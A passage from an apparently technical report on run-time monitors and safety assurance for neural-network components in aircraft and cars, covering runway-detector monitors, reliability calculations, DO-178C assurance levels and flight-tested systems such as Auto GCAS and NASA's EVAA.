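Dario and colleagues tested the same four measures on runway images that they had degraded in five ways, each at three strengths. At the strongest brightness setting, the runway detector was wrong on 60.5% of images. The monitor rejected every image, including the 39.5% that the detector got right. In the densest fog, it rejected 94% of the correct answers. With medium "frosted" blur, the detector was wrong on 38.6% of images, and the monitor caught only about one in six of these errors. Dario and colleagues accept a high rejection rate for degraded images because they consider such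 images rare. At an airport that often has fog, the monitor would reject many correct answers.

### Familiar images and wrong answers

The toy runway detector can be right about an unusual input and wrong about a typical one. Suppose that in all its training pictures of runways, the central strip had brightness *c* between 0.8 and 1.0 and the ground had brightness *e* between 0.2 and 0.4. A runway on black volcanic ground might have *c* = 0.9 and *e* = 0.05. That is outside the training range, but the score is 2 × 0.9 − 0.05 − 0.5 = 1.25, so the detector correctly identifies the runway. The concrete road through dark grass, with *c* = 0.9 and *e* = 0.3, is in the middle of the range, but the detector mistakes it for a runway.

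The network can therefore give a wrong answer for an image that is within the ODD and similar to the training data. For such errors, Dario and colleagues use a third type of monitor that looks for signs of failure in the network's internal values or output. They tested one monitor of each type on a small runway detector, using 2,212 synthetic images of 79 runways that it had not trained on. The ODD monitor checked the aircraft's position and attitude against a cone-shaped approach path. Only 64% of the original training images were within that cone, so they removed the rest before training.

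They counted an answer as correct only if the predicted box and the runway's true box overlapped by at least 70% of their combined area. By this strict standard, the detector was wrong on 20.2% of images. They report each monitor's results as shares of all images. The rates below are recalculated as shares of the wrong or right answers.

| Monitor | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected |
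|---|---|---|
| ODD | 23% | 20% |
| Out-of-distribution | 20% | 19% |
| Network's internal values | 20% | 8% |
| All three together | 48% | 39% |

The first two monitors did little better than rejecting images at random. Together, the three monitors rejected almost half of the wrong answers, but much of this was because the system accepted only 59% of the images. Of the accepted answers, 17.7% were wrong, compared with 20.2% without any monitor.

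Dario and colleagues chose simple monitors to illustrate their classification, and better ones may exist. They conclude that the loss of availability is too great for safety-critical use. An ODD monitor is still necessary because the test evidence does not apply outside the ODD, but these results give little reason to expect it to catch a network's individual mistakes.

### Uncertainty and the check from satellite navigation

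A network can also learn to estimate its own error. In work by Stanford University and an Airbus unit, Valentin, Katz and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System*, trained a network to locate the four corners of a runway and give a standard deviation σ for each coordinate. The training penalizes both unjustified confidence and unnecessary doubt. In its standard form, the penalty for an error *e* in one coordinate is

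*e*²/(2σ²) + ln σ

If the error is 4 pixels, the penalty is 8.0 for σ = 1, 1.9 for σ = 4 and 2.8 for σ = 16, so the penalty is lowest when σ matches the network's typical error.

The networks' average error was between 0.5 and 0.8 pixels, depending on the design. The predicted uncertainties (σ) were nearly calibrated, meaning that errors fell within the predicted ranges about as often as they should. Valentin and colleagues suggest increasing σ by about 20% to correct slight overconfidence. But calibration on familiar images does not ensure calibration on unfamiliar ones, where a network can be badly wrong and still output a small σ.

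They therefore added a check from satellite navigation called receiver autonomous integrity monitoring (RAIM). A satellite receiver usually gets more signals than it needs to calculate its position. It finds the position that fits them best, and if the remaining mismatch is too large, at least one signal is probably faulty.

Four runway corners supply eight pixel coordinates, while the aircraft's position and orientation are only six unknowns. Software finds the position and orientation that best explain the corners, calculates where the corners of the real runway would then appear, and measures the differences *r*. The test statistic is

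*T* = Σ(*r*/σ)²

If the errors are Gaussian and σ is correct, *T* follows a chi-squared distribution with 8 − 6 = 2 degrees of freedom, and the probability that it exceeds a threshold *t* is e^(−*t*/2). A threshold of 13.8 gives one false alarm per 1,000 images. At 30 images a second with independent errors, that is 108 an hour. Raising the threshold to 23 reduces this to about one an hour, but larger faults can then go undetected.

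In one failure, the network placed the far end of the runway 184 metres too close. The real runway could not look like that from any aircraft position, so the mismatch was large. When Valentin and colleagues simulated the same error in all their validation images, the values of *T* were clearly separate from the normal ones. This is good evidence that *T* can reveal this kind of fault, but they did not test a range of smaller errors. They also cropped each image around the runway beforehand, so the test did not cover finding the runway.

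The check can miss errors that are consistent with each other, because the fit can adjust to match them. If all four corners shift left together, a slightly different heading may fit them almost perfectly. Valentin and colleagues acknowledge that the check gets worse as the errors become more correlated, and that it cannot detect perfectly correlated ones. A misaligned camera could cause such errors. A parallel runway of the same size would also pass the check, because it has the expected shape.

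Doubling σ divides *T* by four, so a fault that would have scored 40 scores 10, which is below the threshold of 13.8, and goes undetected. Valentin and colleagues say that slight underconfidence, meaning a σ that is slightly too large, keeps the check sensitive at the cost of more false alarms, but their formula implies the opposite, because a larger σ lowers *T* and hides faults.

Bruvik and colleagues, some of whom belong to the same group, calculate how wrong the position could be when the test finds no fault. Their bound on the error, called the "protection level", holds with a stated probability even if there is an undetected fault. In flight, software compares the protection level with an alert limit, the largest error allowed for the operation. If the protection level is 14 metres and the limit is 10, the system signals that it is unavailable and the aircraft uses other instruments.

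Without assumptions about the faults, the protection level would be infinite, because an error of any size could go undetected in the fit. The method therefore starts with a list of possible faults, such as one wrong corner, and a probability for each. Suppose one corner is wrong in 1 of every 10,000 images and the permitted risk from this fault is 1 in 10 million. The protection level must then be large enough that, when a corner is wrong, an undetected error exceeds it at most 1 time in 1,000. The result depends on the figure of 1 in 10,000, which is hard to establish for a neural network in new conditions. The list must also include faults that move several corners at once, or the calculation must allow for the risk of leaving them out.

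### Monitors that are themselves learned

The third monitor in the study by Dario and colleagues is learned. During development, software takes every correct detection in the training set and records the values in the detector's last layer before the output. It then sorts these values into groups and draws a multidimensional box around each group. In flight, the monitor rejects a detection whose values are outside all the boxes.

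The flight code consists of simple comparisons, and a developer could verify it under DO-178C. The limits of the boxes are harder to justify because they come from data, and no written requirement justifies accepting an internal value of 3.1 but rejecting 3.3. Structural coverage cannot reveal a wrong limit or a wrong network weight. An autoencoder learns to reproduce normal images and signals an unusual one by reproducing it badly. Because it is itself a learned network, using it as the monitor raises the whole assurance problem again.

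The difficulty varies between monitors. The limits on brightness and edges also come from data, but an engineer can understand what they measure and review them. Valentin and colleagues' consistency check uses ordinary geometry, although its σ comes from the network under test.

A learned monitor can also fail at the same time as the network. In the strongest image noise, the runway detector was wrong on 81.6% of images, and the box monitor caught only about 6% of these errors, compared with 20% of errors on the normal test images. Dario and colleagues explain that such a monitor depends on the network's internal values, so whatever disturbs the network can disturb the monitor. They recommend filtering out degraded images first. That helps with obvious damage, but under medium frosted blur, the filter and the box monitor each missed most of the errors.

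### When the monitor may use the learned output

If unverified information can mislead a monitor, the obvious rule is to keep it out. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) sets out conditions for relaxing that rule and applies them to road vehicles. Lui Sha, one of the inventors of Simplex, is a co-author.

They start from an earlier design in which a laser scanner and a conventional algorithm check for obstacles that the network has missed. The algorithm is guaranteed to detect an obstacle at distance *x* if its height is at least *kx* + *b*, where *k* and *b* depend on the scanner and the algorithm. This guarantee determines the highest speed at which the car can always stop in time. But the safety software has no information about where the lanes are, so it also makes emergency stops for harmless objects beside the car's path.

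In the new design, the safety software uses the network's estimate of the lanes. It brakes for an obstacle in the car's own lane, releases the throttle for one in an adjacent lane and ignores the rest. The guarantee holds under these conditions:

- The borrowed output comes from a function that is independent of the monitored one, meaning that neither supplies information to the other, even indirectly.
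- Information flows from the sensors to a single final planning or control function, without loops.
- The borrowed output is correct.
- The safety software is within its verified limits, its checks never approve an unsafe action, and a safe action is always available. For the car, this means that the sensors work and the obstacles are stationary.

The first condition rules out any output that feeds the obstacle detector, because a single fault in that output could cause errors in both the detector and the safety software.

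In simulation, Bansal and colleagues made the network miss an obstacle and ran each design ten times. With the obstacle in the next lane, the car finished its route in seven runs with the new design and one with the old. Neither design caused a collision. With the obstacle in the car's own lane, the car stopped in time in every run with either design, but crashed in all ten with the network alone. The gain is large, but it comes from a few runs of one simple scenario without other traffic.

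The safety software can also report to the planner which constraint a proposed action would violate, and the planner can then propose another action. The safety software still checks the new action and overrides it if necessary. In a separate simulator, this feedback allowed 29 of 39 runs to finish despite an obstacle in the lane.

Much of the argument depends on the lane estimate being correct. Bansal and colleagues compare this condition to assuming that the brakes work, since a car with a faulty lane estimate is already in danger. But when the lane estimate was wrong, the older safety software would still brake for an obstacle, while the new software might ignore it. Suppose a lane fault alone causes an accident with probability 0.2, an uncorrected obstacle fault does so with probability 0.9, and a lane fault misleads the new software with probability 0.5. If the lane and obstacle functions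 both fail, their equations give an accident probability of 0.2 with the older software, 0.56 with the new software and 0.92 with no safety software.

The definition of independence also allows the two functions to share inputs. In the experiment, both outputs came from one learned model and the same camera and laser data, so a dirty lens could affect both. Bansal and colleagues assume that the sensors do not fail.

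An aircraft could meet the conditions most easily while taxiing, when it can usually brake to a stop like a car. In the air, it would need a recovery function that works even if the borrowed output is wrong.

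## How much safety credit a monitor can earn

A monitor that catches some of a learned component's failures makes the aircraft safer, but an authority will ask how much safer. The obvious way to find out is to fly the whole system, monitor included, and count its failures. This works only for modest targets. If a system fails at random λ times per hour, the probability that it runs for *T* hours without a failure is e^(−λ*T*). To be 95% confident that the true rate is no higher than λ, a tester needs enough failure-free hours to bring this probability down to 5%, so

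*T* = −ln(0.05)/λ ≈ 3/λ

For a limit of one failure in a billion hours, *T* is about three billion hours. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year would need 1,000 years, and a single failure would lengthen the test.

### What testing can show

Butler and Finelli of NASA looked for ways around this problem in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* and found none. They considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. If 10,000 copies ran continuously, the first failure would take 114 years on average.

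One possible shortcut is to record how the failure rate falls as programmers fix bugs, and extrapolate. Butler and Finelli fitted such a model to six programs from an earlier experiment. Finding the last bug that kept each program from meeting the target would have taken between 45,000 and 680,000 years. Another shortcut is to run the tests faster than real time. If a program receives one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected test time drops to about 16 months. But a digital flight control system receives ten or more inputs a second, so it has almost no idle time to skip.

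Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, likewise concludes that the levels of reliability anyone can justify scientifically are "relatively modest". Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that measurement is possible in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all, and that developers who merely follow a standard may miss chances to reduce risk. These positions are compatible because modest reliability can be measured. A component that fails on average once in 100 hours will fail about 30 times in 3,000 hours of flight, enough for a fair estimate of its failure rate. Proponents of run-time assurance hope that a developer can measure a modest rate like this one and rely on the monitor for the rest.

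### The basic sum

Let *F* be the number of dangerous failures of the learned component per hour and *m* the share of them that the monitor misses. Let *S* be the number of spurious takeovers per hour and *q* the probability that a recovery fails. In its simplest form, the rate of dangerous events is

*F* × *m* + *S* × *q*

The numbers below are invented to show how the calculation works. The target is one dangerous event in 10 million hours, or 10⁻⁷ per hour, the limit for a hazardous failure.

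| Assumption | Calculation | Rate per hour | Compared with the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| The component fails once in 100 hours; the monitor misses 1 failure in 100,000 | 10⁻² × 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁷ | Equal |
| 1 of the component's failures in 1,000 also blinds the monitor | 10⁻² × 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁵ | 100 times too high |
| One spurious takeover in 1,000 hours; 1 recovery in 10,000 fails | 10⁻³ × 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁷ | Equal |
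| The same recovery function, after justified takeovers | 10⁻² × 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁶ | 10 times too high |

Spurious takeovers alone can therefore use up the whole budget. The simple sum omits the last row, on the assumption that recovery always works when a takeover is justified. Including that row adds a third term, *F* × (1 − *m*) × *q*. With a component this unreliable, even a perfect monitor is not enough unless the recovery function fails less than once in 100,000 uses.

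A miss rate of 1 in 100,000 is also hard to demonstrate. By the same 95% rule, the monitor would have to catch about 300,000 failures in a row. The component would need 30 million flight hours to produce that many, so the developer has to provoke failures in simulation and argue that they resemble the ones that will occur in service. Existing vision monitors miss failures far more often than this. Dario and colleagues combined three monitors, which together missed 52% of a runway detector's wrong answers, although many of those answers were only slightly inaccurate and would not have endangered an aircraft.

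### Failures that come together

The calculation is correct only if *m* describes how the monitor performs when the component fails. Multiplying the component's failure rate by the monitor's error rate on ordinary flights assumes that the two fail independently. That assumption is wrong if, for example, fog causes the network to make errors and also hides the runway from the monitor's camera.

Software engineers met this problem when they tried to protect against bugs by having separate teams write versions of the same program and taking a vote among their outputs. Butler and Finelli give the example of three versions that run once a second and each fail once in a million runs. If the failures are independent, two versions will fail together about once in 100 million hours. Without that assumption, the system could fail as often as once in 100 hours.

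Knight and Leveson tested the assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. According to Butler and Finelli, the experiment ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs, and the versions failed on an average of 0.07% of them. Two independent versions with that failure rate would fail together on about one input in two million. The actual versions failed together far more often, and Knight and Leveson rejected the assumption with 99% confidence.

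The usual explanation is that some inputs are harder than others. Suppose that 1% of inputs are hard, and that each version fails on 7% of the hard inputs and on none of the rest. Each version fails on 0.07% of all inputs, but two versions fail together on 0.01 × 0.07² = 0.0049% of inputs, 100 times the rate for independent failures. This can happen even if the teams did not copy each other or make the same mistake.

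The experiment used conventional programs that failed fairly often, so it does not show how strongly a network's failures are linked to those of its monitor. No practical experiment could show that the link is weak enough. Butler and Finelli consider two versions that each fail once in 100,000 hours. If their failures were independent, both would fail together once in 10 billion hours. If they actually failed together once in 10 million hours, a century of testing would probably show no joint failures, and the testers might wrongly conclude that the versions were independent.

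### A backup that may be perfect

Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, found a way to multiply two probabilities without assuming that two programs fail independently. The work began with the protection system at Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station, where either of two channels can shut down the reactor. The main channel has about 100,000 lines of code, too many to plausibly claim that it has no faults, so it was required to fail on no more than one demand in 1,000. The other channel is hard-wired and far simpler. Littlewood and Rushby call such a channel "possibly perfect", meaning that it might contain no flaw that could cause a dangerous failure.

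Let *p*_A be the probability that the main channel fails on a given demand, and *p*_B the probability that the backup contains a flaw. If the backup has no flaw, the system is safe whatever the main channel does. If it has one, Littlewood and Rushby make the worst-case assumption that the backup fails whenever the main channel does. The system can therefore fail only if the main channel fails and the backup is flawed.

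The backup either has a flaw or doesn't, and this stays the same from one demand to the next. A hard demand that defeats the main channel does not make a flaw in the backup any more likely. An assessor who knows the two probabilities can therefore multiply them:

probability of system failure ≤ *p*_A × *p*_B

The same step fails for two channels that are merely reliable, because a hard demand makes both more likely to fail.

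In practice nobody knows the two probabilities exactly, and a reason to doubt one channel can also be a reason to doubt the other. If the main channel fails a test because its designers misunderstood the requirements, the backup's designers may have misunderstood them too. Littlewood and Rushby represent all such shared doubts with a single number *C*, which they add to the product of the two probabilities. With *C* = 10⁻⁵, *p*_A = 10⁻³ and *p*_B = 10⁻², the result is 2 × 10⁻⁵ per demand. If both channels improved to 10⁻⁴, the product would fall to 10⁻⁸, but the total would still be slightly above 10⁻⁵. They chose a cautious value for *C*, which matches a limit that British nuclear guidance recommends for common-cause faults.

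Littlewood and Povyakalo develop the treatment of this uncertainty further in *Conservative reasoning about epistemic uncertainty for the probability of failure on demand*. One result, which Littlewood and Rushby report, is that an assessor can multiply the claimed bounds and add the doubts. Someone who is 95% sure that *p*_A is below 10⁻⁴ and 90% sure that *p*_B is below 10⁻⁴ can be 85% sure that the system's failure probability is below 10⁻⁸, but a 15% doubt is large for a safety case.

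### Applying the argument to an aircraft monitor

An aircraft's main channel works continuously, so Littlewood and Rushby replace its failure probability with a failure rate:

undetected failures per hour ≤ *M*₁ + *F* × *P*₁

Here *P*₁ is the probability that the monitor has a flaw that could make it miss a failure. *M*₁ is the rate of failures caused by anything the component and the monitor share, such as a sensor.

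They consider values of *P*₁ between 10⁻² and 10⁻⁴ credible for a simple, extensively analyzed channel. For the component that fails once in 100 hours, even the best of these values gives 10⁻⁶ per hour, ten times the target in the table above. The component would have to improve to one failure in 1,000 hours to meet that target, and to one in 100,000 hours to meet the limit of 10⁻⁹ for a catastrophic failure. These results leave out *M*₁. If dirt on a shared lens made both the network and the monitor fail once in 100,000 hours, that failure rate alone would exceed both targets.

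The bound is pessimistic because a flawed monitor would still catch many failures, but its inputs are less certain than its algebra. Littlewood and Rushby acknowledge that nobody has experience in assessing the probability that a program is imperfect, and they offer their values as plausible examples. They hope the good record of software developed to the highest assurance levels will eventually support much lower probabilities.

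### Monitors that act wrongly

Their analysis also covers monitors that intervene when they should not. If *c*₁ is the cost of a missed failure and *c*₂ the cost of a needless intervention, then

risk per hour ≤ *c*₁(*M*₁ + *F* × *P*₁) + *c*₂(*M*₂ + *F*₂ × *P*₂)

*P*₂ is the probability that the monitor has a flaw that could trigger it needlessly, *F*₂ is how often a monitor with such a flaw would trigger needlessly, and *M*₂ covers shared causes. The second half does not include the learned component's failure rate, so improving the component does not reduce this part of the risk. If a needless intervention is dangerous, Littlewood and Rushby suggest that *P*₂ may have to be as low as 10⁻⁶. If thorough testing of the monitor shows that *F*₂ is small, the requirement on *P*₂ could be relaxed to about 10⁻³.

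American Airlines Flight 903 shows how high *c*₂ can be. On 12 May 1997 the aircraft, an Airbus A300, went into a series of stalls. A monitor checked whether the data from one of the aircraft's data links, called a bus, were physically plausible. It treated a roll rate above 40 degrees per second as a sign that the bus had failed. The aircraft was in fact rolling that fast, but the monitor triggered a reset of the bus, and the pilots' main instrument displays went blank while they were trying to recover.

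The failure came from the assumption that a high roll rate means a faulty bus. The monitor worked exactly as specified, so a lower probability of flaws would not have helped. Littlewood and Rushby point out that "perfect" is the wrong word for an assumption like this, because it holds in some situations and fails in others. Its reliability therefore has to be measured.

This limits the argument's use for learned components. A monitor that compares a drone's measured height with a threshold can be possibly perfect, if the height measurement is good and the threshold is right. A monitor that rejects unusually dark images can have flawless code and still miss most of the network's errors, because darkness is only loosely related to error. Its miss rate *m* and its rate of spurious takeovers have to come from tests.

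Littlewood and Rushby's other case is an Airbus A340 that lost power in two of its four engines on 8 February 2005. Two computers controlled the flow of fuel between tanks, and the aircraft used whichever one appeared healthier. Both had known faults, and the one in use could not send its commands, so the tanks feeding the two engines ran dry while other tanks still held plenty of fuel. A separate device monitored the fuel level, but the warning computer ignored its alarm unless both control computers had failed, probably to prevent false alarms. A flawed idea of what counted as a healthy computer thus disabled both the fuel control and the monitor.

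Littlewood and Rushby recommend taking the monitored properties from the aircraft's safety case instead of from the component's own requirements. In the A340, a monitor that checked how fuel was distributed between tanks would have raised the alarm much earlier, probably without many false alarms.

### From failure rates to assurance levels

Regulators do not accept a probability for software faults, so the credit for a monitor is a lower design assurance level for the component it checks. The lower level is justified because the monitor turns a wrong output into a missing one. If a false runway position could cause a crash, but losing the position only forces the pilot to go around, then the monitored component can no longer cause a crash by itself. DO-178C's guidance on safety monitoring therefore allows the monitored software to be developed to the level required for loss of its function.

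ARP4754, the industry's guidance on developing aircraft systems, applies similar reasoning to designs with several independent components: one is developed to the full assurance level the system requires, and the others may be developed to a lower one. Littlewood and Rushby cite its suggestion that a level C main channel and a level A monitor can together make a level A system.

In *Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems*, Fenn, Nicholson and colleagues (2023) apply this to machine learning. If the monitor, switch and recovery function are at level A, the learned component can be no lower than level C. The monitor must correctly detect all of the component's failure conditions under all operating conditions, and none of those failures may be able to disable the monitor. Partitioning could satisfy the last requirement, but Fenn and colleagues are unsure whether the others can be met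 for a learned component. Requiring complete detection is stricter than the basic sum, which can tolerate a few misses if the component is reliable enough.

This floor is stricter than ASTM's practice as Nagarajan and colleagues describe it, in which the learned component needs no particular level. Fenn and colleagues base the floor on ARP4754A, the 2010 edition. LDRA's *DO 178C Technical Briefing* cites a newer edition, ARP4754B, as the basis for allocating levels, so a developer starting now would have to confirm that the floor still applies under that edition.

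A developer can also claim the reduction only once. Suppose an aircraft has two independent landing systems, one at level A and the other at level C because the first backs it up. The designer of the level C system cannot claim a second reduction by putting a monitor around a neural network inside it.

### How the architecture affects the level

Fenn and colleagues compare several architectural patterns, which are standard ways of combining components.

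| Pattern | How it works | Effect on the learned component's level |
|---|---|---|
| Single channel | The component works alone | No reduction |
| Active monitor | A monitor disconnects the component or marks its output as invalid | Level C in a level A function is conceivable if losing the function is tolerable |
| Backup | The component detects its own failure and hands over | Level C is conceivable, but networks are poor at diagnosing themselves |
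| Run-time assurance | A monitor switches to an assured alternative | Level C, under the conditions above |
| Input partitioning | The network handles some inputs and conventional software the rest | No reduction |

The last row describes the ACAS Xu hybrid. For any given input, either the network or the lookup table supplies the advisory, never both, so each needs the full assurance level of the collision-avoidance function. The hybrid therefore doesn't make the network any easier to certify.

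Fenn and colleagues also examine two ideas from the car industry. The first replaces an uncertain estimate, such as the grip of the road, with a worst-case value. Some versions accept more uncertainty when the situation seems less risky. Fenn and colleagues object that this trades safety margin for performance, which conflicts with the fail-safe principles for aircraft. The second idea enlarges the box that a network draws around each detected object, so that the box is sure to contain the whole object. This corrects for an inaccurate box but doesn't help when the network misses an object entirely.

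The credit also depends on where the designer draws the boundary of the learned component. Most networks receive images that other software has cropped or rescaled. If the monitor uses those processed images, the software that produces them must be assured to the same level as the monitor. Giving the monitor the raw images avoids that requirement, but the monitor must then do its own processing and stay synchronized with the network.

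### The gap between level C and level D

In *Toward Design Assurance of Machine-Learning Airborne Systems*, Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel examined how far a neural network can meet the existing DO-178C standard. They trained a network to find airport signs in camera images and considered three hypothetical uses for it. Reading signs aloud to a pilot who can also see them would be level D. Braking automatically when the pilot ignores a "do not enter" sign would be level C, and guiding an aircraft with no pilot would be level B or A.

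They argue that the network can meet every necessary objective at level D, which does not require structural coverage or detailed low-level requirements, the two demands that fit neural networks worst. They treated the training images as part of the written requirements and had people review them for accuracy and consistency. The test images came from a flight simulator and about 50 frames of real taxiing videos. The network detected more than 99% of the signs, against a requirement of 95%.

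This is their own analysis of a prototype they tested on a desktop computer, and an authority might not agree with it. Meeting level D also doesn't provide a failure rate for the basic calculation. An aircraft that passes 20 signs on each taxi could miss one every five trips and still have a 99% detection rate.

Moving up from level D to level C raises the number of DO-178C objectives from 26 to 62, according to Rapita Systems, which sells software-testing tools. Dmitriev and colleagues identify structural coverage and low-level requirements as gaps from level C up, and list possible substitutes, such as measuring which of a network's neurons the tests activate. They also suggest using dissimilar redundant components to bring a level C function down to level D.

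That suggestion could work where the function starts at level C. It does not help with a level A function if the monitor has already brought the network down to level C, because the developer would be claiming the same reduction twice. For catastrophic failures, the lowest level that Fenn and colleagues allow is therefore one step above the level for which Dmitriev and colleagues argue compliance.

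A developer can avoid the gap by choosing a function whose failure has only minor effects, such as reading signs aloud. The network then qualifies for level D without credit for a monitor. But the aircraft has to be safe without the function, which excludes most of the tasks that make machine learning attractive. The classification also assumes that pilots will keep looking at the signs themselves after months of hearing a system read them correctly.

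*Recommendations on Evidence and Process for Certification of Learning-enabled Components* (Agogino, Brat and colleagues, 2024), written for NASA to inform the FAA's future guidance, lists the kinds of evidence that a learned component needs. It does not address how much evidence is enough at each level of criticality, or how to determine that level and adjust it.

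## Systems tested in simulation and in flight

Run-time assurance has been in service longest on fighter aircraft, where the unassured function is a human pilot. Tests with learned components are newer and much smaller. The table compares five systems.

| System | Unassured function | What the monitor checks | What takes over | Approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auto GCAS, US Air Force | Human pilot | Predicted path against stored terrain | Automatic roll to wings level and pull-up | Air Force approval for service |
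| EVAA, NASA | Route-following software or a pilot | Terrain, airspace boundaries, other aircraft | A manoeuvre flown by the existing autopilot | Research flights only |
| Taxiing demonstration, Collins Aerospace | Neural network that locates the centreline | Distance from the centreline | A command to slow down or stop | None; simulation |
| UAS100 drone, Thales | Neural network that proposes a path | The path against obstacles and the drone's performance | A stored path that ends the flight safely | EASA report on the drone's design |
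| X-62A, US Air Force | Learned agents that fly the aircraft | More than 200 flight limits | Automatic stabilization, then a safety pilot | Military test programme |

### A safety net for fighter pilots

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) protects a human pilot who has passed out, become disoriented or fixated on a target. It contains no learned component. The software predicts the aircraft's path and compares it with a digital terrain map. If a crash is imminent, it rolls the wings level and pulls up.

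The FAA VAIL Project's *The Ground Collision Avoidance System*, an introduction to open-source versions of such software, lists three design priorities in order: do no harm, do not interfere, and avoid ground collisions. Preventing crashes comes last because a bad intervention can cause one. If the system can't confirm which way up the aircraft is, it switches itself off, since a "pull-up" could steer the aircraft into the ground. Avoiding interference helps keep the system in use, because pilots turn off equipment that keeps interrupting them. With these priorities, the system leaves some dangers to the pilot by design.

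The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* attributes 75% of F-16 fatalities to flying a working aircraft into the ground. It estimates that Auto GCAS can prevent 98% of these accidents, which leaves about 2%. That is a large gain for pilots, who seldom fly into the ground, but a learned component that failed once in 100 hours would need a monitor that missed a far smaller share of failures.

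According to Air Combat Command, the laboratory evaluated Auto GCAS over 103 flights, with 1,670 automatic pull-ups and no failures, finishing in autumn 2010. The Air Force started fitting the system to F-16s in September 2014 and had it on more than 600 of them by 2016. The F-35 has carried it since 2019. In the first save, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine, the system pulled an aircraft out of a steep strafing attack just before it would have hit the ground. The laboratory's undated web page credits Auto GCAS with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots.

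The VAIL Project also says that no F-16 has had an accident of this type since the Air Force installed the system. A crash in South Korea in May 2023 qualifies that claim. An F-16 lost part of its electrical power in cloud about 11 seconds after take-off. According to the U.S. Air Force accident report, the pilot's instruments then showed a false horizon with no warning of a failure. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that the inertial navigation system and Auto GCAS were among the equipment that failed in less than 30 seconds. The disoriented pilot descended to about 700 feet and ejected safely.

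This was a common-cause failure, because the power loss both misled the pilot and disabled the system meant to protect a misled pilot. Investigators never identified the faulty part. Auto GCAS also depends on GPS and a terrain database, according to the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Congressional report commends AFRL for life-saving collision avoidance technology*.

### NASA's architecture with several monitors

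NASA's Expandable Variable-Autonomy Architecture (EVAA) grew out of work on Auto GCAS. It extends automatic ground-collision avoidance to drones and light aircraft, and adds monitors for other dangers, such as leaving the permitted airspace or hitting another aircraft. Hook and Skoog, in *Leveraging ASTM Industry Standard F3269-17*, argue that several simple monitors are easier to verify than one that handles everything.

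Each EVAA monitor reports the manoeuvre it requests and the consequence of ignoring that request. When requests conflict, a selector that NASA calls the "moral compass" picks the one that would have the worst consequence if ignored. In *Trustworthy Autonomy Development & Flight Demonstration*, Skoog classes a collision with another aircraft as a loss of life and a collision with the ground as a loss of property. A drone without passengers would therefore avoid the other aircraft first, even at the risk of hitting the ground. Engineers write this ranking before the flight, which makes the choice predictable, but someone has to defend the ranking for each type of aircraft. With passengers on board, for example, a collision with the ground would rank higher.

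EVAA's monitors request a manoeuvre rather than moving the control surfaces themselves. Software called a coupler translates the request into commands for the aircraft's existing autopilot, so NASA can use the same monitors on another aircraft by changing the coupler. EVAA also has a second switch for when sensors or other equipment degrade, so that the safety monitors can keep working in an emergency.

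Flight tests on a small drone began in May 2017. One scenario included a no-fly zone and an obstacle 600 feet tall, and control passed between the route-following software, the airspace monitor and the ground-collision monitor. NASA had deliberately left the monitors unconnected to see how they would interact. NASA's accounts of these flights mention no learned component. The project later planned flights with a larger drone but moved the work to linked simulators because of the pandemic, according to *Resilient Autonomy in the Face of Adversity* (2021). For flights outside restricted airspace, NASA planned to make a case to its own reviewers and the FAA, with a safety pilot watching the drone from the ground.

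*14 CFR Part 23 Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) Certification* (LeClair, Stone and Winiecki, 2024) reports a separate set of flights that tested EVAA on a light aircraft with a commercially available autopilot and autothrottle. The 53 flights, some at 500 feet above the ground, totaled 61.3 flight hours. When the team recreated real accidents in which pilots had flown into terrain, the system avoided the terrain. It seldom intervened needlessly. The flights also exposed critical deficiencies in the EVAA software, so a safety monitor needs as much scrutiny as the function it guards.

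Light aircraft also need a different recovery manoeuvre from fighters. A certified autopilot generally pulls less than 2 g, which leaves less than 1 g of upward acceleration after gravity. From a descent of 30 m/s, an aircraft pulling 2 g loses about 46 metres before it levels off, and one pulling 5 g loses about 11. The gentler pull-up has to start earlier, but the flight data suggested that adding climbing turns to either side can keep the nuisance rate low without a hard pull.

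The autopilot also limits the damage a faulty command from the collision software can do, because it moves the controls only at normal rates. But LeClair and colleagues concede that a single failure could still become hazardous or catastrophic if the crew gets no alert and does nothing. The FAA sponsored the work, although the document carries a notice that it is not FAA policy.

### How EVAA led to the ASTM practice

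Hook and Skoog say that EVAA prompted ASTM F3269. In their account, the FAA heard about the project and responded, "Eureka, You have found the golden ring for certifying autonomy". ASTM then set up a working group to capture the concept and published the first edition of the standard in October 2017. Skoog's other presentation gives a more restrained account. It traces NASA's involvement to the agency's collaboration with the FAA on Auto GCAS, and says that NASA checked its research findings with the working group.

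Both accounts come from the leader of the NASA project, so they are likely to emphasize the project's role. EVAA plausibly started the standard, but the standard's basic design is older and goes back to the Simplex architecture. NASA's distinctive contribution was the method for choosing between several monitors.

### A neural network on the taxiway

The Collins Aerospace demonstration replaced the human pilot with a neural network. The network used camera images to estimate how far the aircraft was from the centreline of a runway or taxiway, and a controller used that estimate to steer. The monitors had to keep the aircraft on the pavement without stopping it needlessly, because an aircraft stopped on a runway is a hazard. The demonstration used Boeing's Deep Taxi platform, according to the Assured Autonomy Tools Portal, which hosts results from a US military research programme.

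Cofer (2020), in *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems*, describes three conventional estimates of the distance from the centreline:

- The preferred one adds up the velocity measured by GPS over time.
- The second finds the painted line with ordinary edge and pattern detection. It takes over if GPS is unavailable or less accurate, and it also corrects the position used by the first.
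- The third adds up measured accelerations. It is a last resort, starting from the best available GPS or camera estimate.

The order reflects how fast the errors grow. A steady GPS velocity error of 0.05 m/s produces a position error of 3 metres after a minute. A steady acceleration error of 0.01 m/s² produces only half a metre after ten seconds but 18 metres after a minute, so the inertial estimate can cover a short gap but not a whole taxi.

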